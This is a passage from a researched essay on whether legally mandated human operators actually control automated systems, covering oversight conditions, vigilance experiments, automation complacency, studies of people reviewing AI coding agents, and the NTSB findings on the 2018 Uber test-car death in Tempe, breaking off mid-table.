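# Whether legally mandated human operators exercise real control over automated systems

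## What a required human needs in order to control a machine

Some laws require a person to be present while an automated system works, or to approve what it decides. Legislators and regulators have written or proposed such rules for self-driving trucks and taxis, trains, airliners, health insurance and the management of workers. Unions or professional bodies sought many of these rules to protect jobs. Governments apply similar rules to their own software. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) reports that the researcher Ben Green examined 41 policy documents from around the world and found repeated calls to limit fully automated decisions and to keep room for human discretion.

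Suppose a law requires a licensed driver in the cab of a self-driving truck, and one night the truck fails to detect a stalled car in its lane. To prevent a crash, the driver must be watching the road. She must also realise that the truck is not going to brake, which is harder than seeing the car because the truck did brake on every earlier night. She then needs a wheel and pedals that respond to her, her employer's permission to use them, and enough time to act. The law ensures that she is in the cab, but whether it ensures any of the other conditions depends on its wording and on the nature of the work.

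A *mandate* here is a law, regulation or ordinance, in force or proposed, that requires a person to be present while an automated system works or to approve what it does. An *operator* watches the system while it runs and intervenes if it fails, as the truck driver does. A *reviewer* approves, changes or rejects an automated decision before or after it takes effect, such as a doctor who must sign off on a computer-generated insurance denial. A *nominal operator* satisfies a mandate by being present but lacks the authority, time, information or attention to control the system.

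In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) distinguish the two main roles by what happens if the person does nothing. A gate is someone whose approval the system needs, so if she does nothing, no decision comes out. A switch is someone who can interrupt a system that otherwise runs by itself. If an operator acting as a switch stops paying attention, the system keeps running. An inattentive reviewer acting as a gate can keep clicking "approve", and Baum and Laux deny that she oversees anything, even though the system needs her approval. A reviewer who sees decisions only afterwards is not a gate and can at best undo them.

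The usual scale of vehicle automation comes from *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard from the engineering society SAE International, and has six levels. At Levels 0 to 2 a person drives, with varying amounts of help, and must supervise throughout. From Level 3 upward the system drives. Levels 3 and 4 differ largely in what happens when the system cannot continue, as CleanTechnica's *SAE Clarifies Autonomous Driving Levels* (2021) explains. A Level 3 system hands control back to a driver after some warning, while a Level 4 system never falls back on a driver but works only in the places and conditions its makers designed it for. Level 5 removes that restriction. The levels describe the person's intended role, not their actual behavior, so someone who ignores the road while using Level 1 cruise control is still the driver.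 A law that requires a person in a Level 4 truck therefore adds someone the truck was not designed to rely on.

### Four conditions

Authority means permission to change what the machine does, together with controls that work. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023), a law-review article on rules requiring human operators, describes a clerk at a motor-vehicle office who can answer complaints only with "that's all the computer will let me do". An operator whose stop button does not work also lacks authority. Sterz and colleagues call such controls pseudo-options.

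A human operator needs enough time to act between the first sign of trouble and the harm. Baum and Laux note that when a car brakes by itself in an emergency, it does so too fast for anyone to correct it. Reviewers can also run short of time. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave specialists 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of two exercises with 41 student answers each, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating.

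The operator needs information about what the system is doing, how it tends to fail and what they can do about it. A reviewer who sees a risk score but not the file behind it lacks this information. The operator also needs to be paying attention when the system fails. Sterz and colleagues imagine someone whose job overseeing a fleet of automated vehicles is so uneventful that a normal person could not help drifting off.

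A legislature can grant authority, time and information more or less directly. It can forbid an employer to overrule the driver, set a minimum number of minutes per case, or make the insurer hand over the file. But it cannot make a person attentive by ordering it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) points out that people are poorly suited to long passive monitoring. They detect fewer rare signals the longer they watch (the vigilance decrement), and they check a machine less once it has proved mostly reliable (automation complacency). If attention were not also a requirement, a mandate that gave a driver full power over the truck and then eight hours with nothing to do would pass inspection.

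A law can shape the job so that the operator is more likely to pay attention. US railroad rules on the design of train-control systems partly do this. According to Crootof and colleagues, the rules require designers to keep the human operator "in the loop" for at least thirty minutes at a time, to warn her adequately before she must act, and to give her timely feedback on what the automation has done and why.

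Sterz and colleagues offer the most developed account of what an overseer needs. They take the reduction of risk to be the main aim of oversight and hold that a person oversees effectively if and only if she meets four requirements:

- causal power: she can establish a sufficient causal connection to the relevant part of the world;
- epistemic access: she has sufficient knowledge of her decision situation;
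- self-control: she can decide for any course of action open to her and follow through with it;
- fitting intentions: she wants to do what her role demands.

The list from Sterz and colleagues overlaps with the four conditions without matching them. Authority covers most of what they call causal power, and information covers most of epistemic access. Attention falls under self-control, which they say a person also lacks when severely sleep-deprived or having a seizure. They do not list time separately, but treat time pressure as something that reduces knowledge, when a warning leaves only a few seconds to make sense of it, and in extreme cases power, when an override is available for only a split second. Listing time separately is useful in practice because a statute can specify how much is required, and an employer can take it away without changing anyone's formal powers.

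Sterz and colleagues require fitting intentions, which have no counterpart among the four conditions. This omission matters because a person can have authority, time, information and attention and still prefer not to intervene. Sterz and colleagues describe a hiring manager who must guard against unfairness but also invite only the strongest candidates, when the only way to correct the unfairness is to invite some who look weaker. They also suggest that people who must file a report after every override may stop overriding. The four conditions are therefore necessary for control, but they do not guarantee that anyone will use it. Neither the four conditions nor Sterz and colleagues' requirements include competence. Sterz and colleagues leave it out because it roughly means knowing what to do and being able to do it, which their other requirements already cover.

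### The chance of catching a failure

The person has to get through several steps in sequence, so the chances multiply:

P(catch) = P(attends) × P(recognises the failure, given that she attends) × P(acts effectively in time, given that she recognises it)

The first factor depends on attention, and the second depends mostly on information. The third depends on authority and time, though too little time also makes recognition harder.

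Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that an operator is attending 60 percent of the time, recognises 80 percent of the failures that occur while she attends, and acts effectively on 70 percent of those she recognises. She then acts effectively on only about a third of all failures (0.6 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.336), even though each individual rate is at least 60 percent.

A product of probabilities can never exceed its smallest factor. Perfect recognition would raise this operator's chance of success from 0.34 to 0.42. But if boredom has reduced her watching to one moment in twenty, her chance is 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.028, and perfect recognition and reactions would raise it only to 0.05. If the brake pedal is disconnected, her chance is zero, however alert and well informed she is.

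Engineers who assess nuclear plants use a fuller version of the same sum. Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra, in *The NRC's New Human Reliability Analysis Method IDHEAS-ECA*, describe the method of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which divides a task into detection, understanding, decision-making, action and coordination between teams. The probability that the person fails is

P = 1 − (1 − Pc)(1 − Pt)

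where Pc is the probability that she makes an error even though she has enough time, and Pt is the probability that the action takes longer than the situation allows. The chance of success is then (1 − Pc)(1 − Pt), again a product. The method keeps being rushed apart from being too late. Stress from time pressure makes mistakes likelier and counts toward Pc. Pt covers the cases in which even a faultless response would arrive after the harm. Calmer or better-trained people bring down Pc, but if the warning comes one second before impact, Pt stays close to 1 for everybody.

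Whether an operator improves safety depends on both the failures she catches and the harm she causes by intervening when the machine was right. Gaube and colleagues note that human oversight can itself introduce errors and biases. Suppose the truck in the invented example makes 10,000 trips and fails dangerously on 10 of them. The operator prevents about 3.4 crashes. If she also intervenes wrongly on one in every thousand of the other trips, she makes about 10 wrong interventions. If more than about a third of those end in a crash as bad as the ones she prevents, the truck would have been safer without her. As the machine improves, she has fewer failures to catch, so her wrong interventions matter more.

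Real figures are harder to find. Crootof and colleagues report two from Michigan, whose unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to accuse benefit claimants of fraud. A later audit found that 93 percent of the accusations were wrong when the system acted alone, and 44 percent were still wrong when a human reviewer took part. The reviewers probably helped a good deal, but the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, so the gap does not measure exactly how much.

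### What a mandate may be for

All this assumes that the human is there to prevent harm. Crootof and colleagues list nine reasons policymakers might require a human, several of which have little to do with the machine's performance. Three of the nine, besides preventing harm, are relevant to the mandates that unions and professional bodies have sought.

One reason to require a human operator is to preserve jobs. Crootof and colleagues call this the "warm body" role, and the person fills it merely by being there. Another reason is to slow the machine's operation or its spread through an industry. For instance, a regulator could slow high-frequency trading by requiring a person to approve each trade. A mandate may also give the public someone to hold responsible when things go wrong.

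A mandate can achieve one of these aims and fail at another. Requiring a driver in every automated truck preserves the driver's job, even if the driver is asleep, and slows adoption by making the truck more expensive to run. But it may do nothing about the stalled car. Conversely, a few well-informed reviewers with time and real power might prevent a great deal of harm while saving very few jobs.

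Crootof and colleagues object less to rules that protect jobs than to presenting those rules as a way to correct the machine's errors. Advocates often do this, and lawmakers who believe them may overlook other remedies, such as requiring the machine to perform better. If an automated truck must have an alert human at the wheel, they write, everyone involved should know whether she is there to correct errors, keep a job, or absorb liability.

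That last possibility is the most troubling, because it doesn't require the person to control anything. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for someone who takes the blame for a system they had little control over. Sterz and colleagues argue that moral responsibility consists of causal power, epistemic access and self-control, so a nominal operator who lacks one of them is not morally responsible for the failure, whatever a court may decide. Crootof and colleagues similarly write that a person might legitimately bear responsibility if she has "the power, information, judgment, and time" to make the final decision. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) warns lawmakers against scapegoating because these arrangements often fail in ways the person could not have influenced. People in this position seem to sense some of this. In *Don't blame me* (2026), a study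 of people overseeing a drone, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the drone's crash.

### Reading a law against the conditions

Any mandate meant to prevent harm can be assessed with the same questions. Does it let the person stop or overrule the machine, and does it protect her from punishment for doing so? How much time does it guarantee her? What does it require that she be able to see? Does it address attention, for example by limiting the length of a shift or the number of machines one person watches? When a mandate leaves out one of these conditions, the person may still have it, but only because an employer or manufacturer chose to provide it.

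Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing". Baum and Laux argue that a person who approves every output without thought could satisfy this wording. The EU's AI Act requires more. As Bauer (2026) summarises Article 14(4) in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. They must also remain alert to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation instead of examining the evidence oneself. Article 26 of the Act also requires organisations that use such systems to choose overseers who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support".

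Both articles of the AI Act cover authority. Under the Commission's 2026 draft guidelines, as Bauer reads them, a company cannot escape the high-risk category by adding a person who cannot in fact overturn the output. The articles also cover information, through requirements on understanding and training. Neither mentions time, unless "support" includes it. They address attention only through a duty to remain alert, and Bauer observes that a regulator can check whether a company assigned and trained someone far more easily than whether that person could really step in. Lawmakers have postponed these high-risk duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for hiring, credit and the other listed uses.

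## Experiments on people who watch for rare failures

Psychologists have been measuring how well people notice rare signals since the Second World War. During the war, British airborne radar observers flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay, watching their screens for the small blips that marked German submarines. They were well trained and had good reason to try hard, but the longer they watched, the more blips they missed, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter published by the US National Research Council. The Royal Air Force asked for a study, and the psychologist Norman Mackworth took it on.

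Mackworth built the Clock Test as a simple stand-in for the radar screen. A six-inch pointer moved around a blank white face in equal steps, one every second. Now and then it skipped a step, and the participant had to report the skip. The pointer skipped 12 times in 20 minutes, so about one movement in a hundred was a signal. According to Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, some participants watched for one hour, some for two, and some for two half-hours with a half-hour break between them.

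Accuracy fell by about 10 percent after the first half-hour and then declined more slowly for the rest of the two hours. Participants who took the break recovered completely. Mackworth also tried two ways of keeping people alert. Some participants waited for a telephone message, which came after an hour and urged them to try harder. Waiting for the call made them worse overall, but their detections rose sharply when it came. Others had a second display on which an aircraft entered a "danger zone" after an hour, and they knew beforehand to expect more signals then. That made no difference. A legal duty to remain alert, such as the one in the EU's AI Act, resembles the advance warning more than the telephone call.

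Later laboratories found the same decline from different starting points. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, reproduces three curves from tasks with about 30 signals an hour. Detection fell from near 85 percent to about 75 in one, and from around 70 percent to slightly above 50 in the other two. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, the decline ends after 20 to 35 minutes, with at least half of it in the first 15. A rule that limits an operator's shift to eight or ten hours may prevent exhaustion, but it does little about a decline that is complete within 35 minutes.

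### Why detections fall

An observer who misses more signals may have become worse at telling signals from ordinary events. She may also have become more reluctant to report a doubtful one, or she may have stopped looking. Signal detection theory, which psychologists began applying to vigilance in the early 1960s, distinguishes poorer discrimination from greater reluctance by counting false alarms as well as hits. If H is the share of signals she reports and F the share of ordinary events she wrongly reports, then

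d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle. Her sensitivity is d′, and c is her criterion, which rises as she demands more evidence before she responds.

Suppose an operator reports 84 percent of failures and 16 percent of normal events at the start of her watch. Then z(H) is 1 and z(F) is −1, so d′ is 2 and c is 0. An hour later she reports 69 percent of failures and 7 percent of normal events, so z(H) is 0.5 and z(F) is −1.5. Her sensitivity (d′) is still 2, but her criterion (c) has risen to 0.5. She can tell failures from normal events as well as before, but she catches fewer failures because she has become more reluctant to report them.

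Researchers have argued since 1963 about whether sensitivity or the criterion changes. Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory found that only the criterion moved, while Jane Mackworth and M. M. Taylor found falling sensitivity in a version of the clock task. In 1979 Raja Parasuraman tried to reconcile these results, concluding that sensitivity fell only when events came quickly and the observer had to compare each one with a remembered standard, as when listening for a slightly louder tone in a rapid series. A 1995 meta-analysis by See and colleagues found that losses of sensitivity were much more widespread. Across 138 conditions from 42 studies, the average effect size was 0.73, and the great majority of conditions showed some loss.

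Part of that loss may be an artefact. Thomson and colleagues pointed out in 2016 that people in these tasks often make almost no false alarms from the start. If such a person grows more cautious, H can fall but F can barely fall further, so the formula gives a lower d′ even if sensitivity hasn't changed. They asked people to watch a stream of words for four-legged animals and, for one group, added the names of creatures without four legs to tempt them into false alarms. When they analysed only the four-legged animals and these lures, they found a shift in the criterion but not in sensitivity. *The vigilance decrement* accepts that the artefact is real but agrees with critics who thought Thomson and colleagues had neglected much of the older evidence.

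An observer who has stopped looking is harder to identify because, like a cautious observer, she makes fewer hits and fewer false alarms. In 2021, McCarley and Yamani distinguished the two by varying the strength of the signals. Someone whose sensitivity has dropped mainly misses faint signals, while someone whose attention has lapsed misses obvious ones too. They found evidence of lower sensitivity, a stricter criterion and lapses of attention. When another team applied the method to a large existing data set, lapses accounted for what had looked like a loss of sensitivity. In the product from the previous section, lapses reduce P(attends), while lower sensitivity and a stricter criterion both reduce P(recognises).

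Theories of why this happens fall into roughly three groups. According to resource theories, sustained attention is hard work and uses up a limited supply of mental resources. According to understimulation theories, the watch is so monotonous that arousal drops or the mind wanders. According to expectancy theories, people gradually learn how rare signals are and adjust how readily they report them.

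These accounts predict different effects when the watch gets busier. If attention runs out, a more demanding watch should produce a steeper decline. Faster streams of events do have that effect, as do irregular streams, which prevent observers from taking short rests between events. When Jerison had people monitor three displays at once, the decline began with the first signal. But Adams and his colleagues had people watch between 6 and 36 sources for several hours and found little or no decline, as the understimulation account predicts, although participants missed many signals throughout. Loeb and colleagues found that added mental demand helps only up to a fairly low level, beyond which the decline returns.

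Different evidence supports the expectancy account. Craig analysed 30 published studies and found that observers tend to report more signals than there are at first, then cut back toward the true rate. People trained on frequent signals also detect more of them later, whatever the rate has become. *The vigilance decrement* endorses Broadbent's old view that no single theory will explain everything, which is hard to dispute given the results on task difficulty.

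### When failures are very rare

Expectancy matters most for an operator whose machine almost never fails. People searching for targets miss a larger share of them when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Baddeley and Colquhoun found a similar effect in 1969. They showed people a row of six discs every two seconds and asked them to report when one disc was slightly larger. They varied the share of rows with a larger disc from 2 to 36 percent, and both hits and false alarms rose with that share.

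Signal detection theory gives a reason why even a perfectly rational observer would behave this way. If p is the share of events that are failures, the criterion that minimises the total cost of her errors is

c = (1/d′) × ln[ ((1 − p)/p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss) ]

If an observer with a d′ of 2 considers misses and false alarms equally bad, her best policy catches 76 percent of failures when 36 percent of events are failures. When 2 percent are failures, her best policy catches only 17 percent of them, because nearly every doubtful event is normal. If she considers a miss 49 times worse than a false alarm, her best policy at that same 2 percent rate catches 84 percent, but she will intervene needlessly about nine times for every failure she catches.

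So an employer can make an operator miss failures without distracting her or changing her formal powers. If she is reprimanded for each unnecessary stop and a missed failure usually has no consequence, it makes sense for her to adopt a strict criterion. Mandates that protect her from punishment for stopping the machine therefore affect what she recognises as a failure, as well as her authority to act on it.

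### Automation that usually works

Mackworth's participants watched a pointer without help from a machine, whereas a legally mandated operator usually supervises a system that handles most problems itself. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes an experiment on this kind of supervision. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh published the journal account in 1993 and presented it as the first direct evidence of how automation complacency affects performance.

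Twenty-four adults worked at a simplified flight simulator with three tasks on one screen. Two were manual: they kept a drifting target centred with a joystick and kept two fuel tanks at the right level by switching pumps. The third was to watch four gauges for malfunctions with the help of a computer, which normally detected a malfunction, lit a red warning and corrected the fault in four seconds. When the computer missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had to notice that a pointer had shifted and press a key within ten seconds. The researchers told participants to concentrate on the joystick and the fuel but warned them that the automation was not completely reliable and that they had to catch whatever it missed.

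Every ten-minute block contained 16 malfunctions. For half the participants, the computer's reliability never changed. It caught 14 of the 16 malfunctions in every block for some of them and 9 for the others. For the remaining participants, it switched between those two levels every ten minutes. After ten blocks, the researchers turned the automation off for the last twenty minutes.

The groups did not differ significantly in the first block, but they did in each of the next eleven. According to the journal account, the gap appeared at about 20 minutes. People with variable automation were soon catching more than 80 percent of the failures, while people with constant automation continued to catch few. When the automation shut down, the constant group improved but still did worse than the variable group.

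Constant reliability hurt monitoring, even when that reliability was low. In the constant group, people whose computer missed 7 of 16 malfunctions did no better than those whose computer missed 2. Average reliability in the variable condition lay between those two levels, so a shortage of failures does not explain the constant group's poorer monitoring.

Parasuraman and colleagues had predicted this result from the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of "premature cognitive commitment", in which a person forms a view of a device on first meeting it and similar encounters later confirm that view. People whose automation behaves identically in every block would decide early how much checking it needs and have no reason to reconsider, while people whose automation changes every ten minutes could not settle on an answer. The result is stronger evidence because they predicted it in advance, but the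 sample of twenty-four people was small, and the experiment recorded what they detected, not what they believed.

In a further experiment, participants had only the gauges to watch. They detected failures very efficiently, and it made no difference whether reliability was constant or variable. This offers limited reassurance about a driver whose sole duty is to watch the road, because Mackworth's participants mostly had a single duty too, and their detection declined within half an hour. Taking away other work frees the operator's attention but leaves the monotony, and if she then finds something else to look at, her attention is divided again.

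### Bainbridge's argument

An operator must notice a failure and also know what to do about it. Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automating a process damages both abilities. She was writing mainly about industrial process plants, with some examples from cockpits.

A designer who thinks people are unreliable automates every task he can and leaves the rest to the operator. These remaining tasks may be an arbitrary collection that nobody has designed as a job. The operator must also monitor the automatic system and take over when it fails.

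Taking over requires manual skill, which fades with disuse. An experienced operator brings a process smoothly to a new level with a few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and corrects, so the process swings around its target. After a long period of watching, an experienced operator may perform like an inexperienced one. She also takes over when something has already gone wrong and the process needs unusual handling, which requires more skill than average.

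An operator's knowledge also fades, since people recall best what they use often. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on operators who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would lack this experience. The operator also needs a current picture of what the process is doing. Operators who ran plants manually would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build this picture. An operator who has been watching passively and must act at once has minimal information to act on.

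Citing Mackworth, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention on a nearly uneventful display for more than about half an hour. An alarm can detect problems instead, but then somebody must notice when the alarm fails. Making the operator keep a written log doesn't solve the problem either, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. More fundamentally, the plant installed a computer because it makes certain decisions faster and better than a person, so the operator cannot check those decisions as they happen. She can only judge whether the results look acceptable, and it is unclear on what basis she could do that if human judgment was inadequate for the task.

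Operators get less practice at intervening as automation becomes more reliable, so Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation may require the most spending on training. When a mandate places a licensed person beside a very reliable machine, she must rely on skill she gained before the machine arrived, unless the law or her employer provides for practice.

The 1992 report offers mildly reassuring evidence about how quickly skill fades. In a separate experiment, Parasuraman and colleagues alternated ten-minute periods of manual and automated control and found no lasting drop in performance when people took a task back. Bainbridge, however, was concerned with skill fading over months or years. Her argument about monitoring has stronger experimental support than her argument about the decay of skill, though she overstated even the monitoring argument, since most observers in vigilance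 experiments get worse but still catch many of the signals.

### How far the laboratory results carry

Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, pooled 37 vigilance studies, none of which was really acceptable by his original standards. Participants had too little practice, and researchers had seldom measured how well they could detect the signal before the watch began, so it was unclear how much of a low score was due to the watch. In his reanalysis, detection of stationary signals declined only slightly, and the decline was complete in about 35 minutes. Detection declined more for signals that required the eyes to move or adjust, and he attributed the difference to eye fatigue. He also noted that performance was less prone to decline in complex situations, with several kinds of target or some background noise, than in simple ones.

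Driving a truck at night is more varied than watching a clock hand, so a supervisor's attention may hold up better than the classic experiments suggest. But the experiments also made detection easier by presenting signals far more often than real systems fail. Mackworth's signals came 36 times an hour, and even the most reliable computer in the simulator missed two malfunctions every ten minutes, while an operator of a mature automated system might wait weeks for a dangerous failure. People are more likely to miss signals when they are rarer, and nobody has run a laboratory watch at rates close to those in practice, so the clock results can't supply a miss rate for real operators. The problem itself first appeared outside the laboratory, among radar observers whose side was losing ships, and prompted the clock experiments.

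Another objection is that "complacency" misdescribes what people are doing. The coding manual for NASA's collection of aviation incident reports defined it as "self-satisfaction" resting on an unjustified assumption that the system is in order, which makes it a fault in the pilot's character. But the simulator participants were told to concentrate on two other tasks, and a malfunction they missed corrected itself after ten seconds. It was reasonable for them to attend to the joystick and neglect some gauges, at least if their computer caught 14 of 16 malfunctions. This is harder to defend for those whose computer caught only 9, who were no more watchful. For a mandate, the distinction affects whom to blame more than how many failures get through, because an operator who has sensibly concluded that checking is rarely worth the effort will miss the rare failure as surely as a careless one.

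*The ironies of human factors* (2025) criticizes the field more broadly for treating variation in human performance as a liability to eliminate or control. It describes this variation as indispensable and says few of the field's own solutions would work without it. Vigilance experiments are poorly suited to measuring its value because the researcher decides beforehand what counts as a signal, so an operator gets no credit for noticing a hazard nobody had listed. Similarly, Bainbridge observed that written procedures cannot cover every possibility and that plants rely on operators to fill the gaps. An operator may therefore be useful for responding to unfamiliar problems even if she is poor at detecting expected ones, provided something brings the unfamiliar problems to her attention.

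### People checking AI agents

In recent experiments, people watch AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, instead of gauges. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed agent systems, 74 percent of which relied primarily on human evaluation.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. Participants had to get the agent's code through automatic checks before handing it over, and were told that passing did not guarantee the code was correct. In two tasks the code was correct. In two it had an error that made the checks fail, with a comment explaining the problem. In the other two it had a silent defect, which passed every check but broke a less obvious requirement and could be found only by reading the code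 carefully or running extra tests.

Participants fixed 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round (28 percent). They then saw how their first solutions had turned out, and fixed 18 of 35 in the second round (51 percent). Because they had both practice and feedback by then, either or both could explain the improvement. Beginner programmers fixed 17 percent of the defects and advanced programmers fixed 57 percent, though there were only six and seven people in those groups. Experience of using AI agents made no measurable difference.

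Participants who missed a defect were usually confident that the code met every requirement, rating their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79 percent of the missed cases with a valid rating. If a mandate required reviewers to certify that they had examined a decision, they would sign sincerely in most cases like these.

These tasks lasted minutes and kept participants busy, so the vigilance decrement does not explain the misses. They look more like the simulator results, with people accepting a green light or a passed check as a sign that all was well. Interviews that Dissanayake and colleagues held beforehand with 12 regular users of AI are consistent with this. One said they become "mindless" once they know the system is doing a good job. Others described deliberately checking less when the stakes were low, which supports the view that some of this neglect is a considered choice. But some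 also said they had realised only afterwards that they weren't checking.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies of how people verify an agent's work. When people reviewed the usual long list of the agent's steps, they missed small errors that had large effects. The researchers then designed an interface that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People using it found errors faster and felt more confident, but their final accuracy did not meaningfully improve.

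It is also hard to guess from a system's accuracy how much checking it needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by 0.3 points. To bring both to 76 percent reliability, people had to review 39.2 percent of one system's work and 29.6 percent of the other's. A statute that fixes the number of reviewers, or of machines per operator, could suit one product and overwhelm the staff of another.

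### Countermeasures

Rest is the best-supported remedy for the vigilance decrement. Mackworth's half-hour break restored performance completely. In a 1958 experiment by Jenkins, 30-second interruptions every five minutes markedly reduced both the fall in detections and the slowing of responses. A law could easily require breaks, but in a moving vehicle it would also have to provide for someone else to watch during them. Feedback on performance also reduced or removed the decline in Mackworth's work, but it is harder to arrange outside the laboratory, where an operator who misses a near-failure may never find out.

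Employers can also insert test failures to make signals less rare and show operators how well they are doing. The carry-over from training with frequent signals suggests this should help. But Bainbridge warned against making the computer fail more often, because operators would stop trusting it. She cited a study in which people made the decisions themselves anyway, and checking the computer added to their workload. Inserting test images into a screening display avoids that problem better than programming a truck to drive badly.

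Test failures may also have to be frequent. In the coding study, participants caught 50 percent of silent defects (12 of 24) when the task immediately before had visibly failed its checks, but 9 percent (1 of 11) when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and the difference was barely significant at the participant level (p = 0.046), so the true drop could be much smaller. If it is close to the observed drop, a monthly drill would do almost nothing for attention, even if it improved skill.

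To maintain operators' skill, Bainbridge suggested letting them control the process by hand for a short period in every shift or, failing that, practise on a simulator. Simulators cannot reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen, so she advised teaching general strategies for unfamiliar faults instead of fixed responses. Intensive practice can also help sustain detection. Fisk and Schneider found no decline in detection over a watch once several hundred trials had made recognising the signal automatic.

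Monitoring operators' attention appeals to regulators because a device can do it continuously, but a device can more readily detect where someone is looking than whether she is thinking about what she sees. Dissanayake and colleagues recorded their participants' gaze, heart activity, breathing and typing. Heart and breathing measures did not distinguish caught defects from missed ones. Some gaze measures seemed to, but the pattern did not hold when the researchers compared the same person's successes and failures. Pauses in typing were a better sign. Participants spent 62 percent of the time not typing on tasks where they resolved the defect and 43 percent where they missed it, a large difference (Cohen's d = 1.29). They also spent nearly twice as long on tasks where they recognised the defect (10.8 minutes against 5.8), though some of the extra time must have gone into repairing it. The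 case is different for drivers, because someone who isn't looking at the road cannot see a stalled car, and a camera can at least detect where she is looking.

Alarms reduce the need for attention. Loud, large or long-lasting signals are easier to catch, detection of sounds declines less over a watch than detection of visual signals, and presenting the same signal to eye and ear together works better than either alone. But a machine can only sound an alarm for a failure it has detected. The truck cannot give a warning about a stalled car it does not register, just as the simulator's green light stayed on and the faulty code passed its checks. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously". She wanted the machine to shut itself down where doing so is simple and cheap. Where a failure develops within seconds and gives no warning, she held that only a reliable automatic response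 will do, and that if engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the system.

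## The 2018 Uber test-vehicle death in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted the car, a Volvo XC90, with an experimental driving system. Rafaela Vasquez sat in the driver's seat as the safety driver, expected to take over when the system erred.

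The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US federal agency that investigates accidents but does not assign legal fault, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Its investigators had the driving system's data and video of the operator, Vasquez, from a camera inside the car, so they could compare what the system detected with where she was looking, almost moment by moment.

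### The last six seconds

The car was travelling at about 44 mph when its radar first detected Herzberg, 5.6 seconds before impact and about 350 feet away. The software classified her as a vehicle. Over the next four seconds it repeatedly switched her classification between vehicle, bicycle and "other", using readings from lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded her previous positions, so it could not calculate that she was walking across the road. It treated objects it classified as "other" as stationary, and it predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in the next lane would continue along that lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and Uber's engineers had not programmed it to allow for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

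The software first placed Herzberg partly in the car's lane 1.5 seconds before impact and planned a path around her. At 1.2 seconds she was fully in the car's way, the planned path no longer worked, and the software registered an emergency. It then delayed braking for one second. Uber had introduced this pause, which it called "action suppression," because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake violently. During the pause the software checked the hazard and the operator could take over, but the car did not alert the operator that the pause had begun. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical companion to the main findings, describes the operator as the "primary countermeasure" in such emergencies.

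After the pause, the software would brake hard only if that would avoid the collision completely. Hard braking would not have avoided it, so the car sounded an alarm 0.2 seconds before impact and planned a gradual slowdown. Without the pause, 1.2 seconds of braking would have taken only about 8 mph off the car's speed, because Uber also limited how fast the braking could build up (to 5 metres per second cubed).

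Vasquez looked down about 6 seconds before impact and looked up about 1 second before it. She turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and she braked 0.7 seconds after impact.

### Whether an attentive operator could have stopped

Radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but a person might not have been able to notice her then, because the car was still finishing a curve beneath a highway overpass and drivers in a curve do not usually scan beyond their own lane. The NTSB therefore also considered the moment 3.9 seconds before impact, when the car came out of the curve 243 feet away. Herzberg had just entered the next lane, where an attentive driver on a straight road would normally look. Streetlights lit her path, and nothing blocked the view.

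The distance a car needs to stop is

d = vt + v²/2a

where v is its speed, t is the driver's reaction time and a is the rate of braking. At 45 mph a car covers 66 feet a second. Marc Green, in *Seeing Pedestrians At Night*, gives about 1.5 seconds as a normal reaction time when a pedestrian enters the lane. Firm braking at 0.7 g, or seven-tenths of the acceleration due to gravity, slows a car by about 22.5 feet per second every second. The car then needs

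d = (66 × 1.5) + 66²/(2 × 22.5) = 99 + 97 = 196 feet

At 45 mph the car covers that distance in about 3 seconds, so an operator who noticed Herzberg 3 seconds before impact would have had just enough room to stop. The table applies the same calculation to other moments. The first two distances come from the NTSB, and the rest assume a steady 45 mph.

| Seconds before impact | Distance | Event at that moment | Result if the operator began to react then |
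|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 350 ft | Radar first detects Herzberg | Stops with about 150 ft to spare |
| 3.9 | 243 ft | Car leaves the curve | Stops with about 47 ft to spare |
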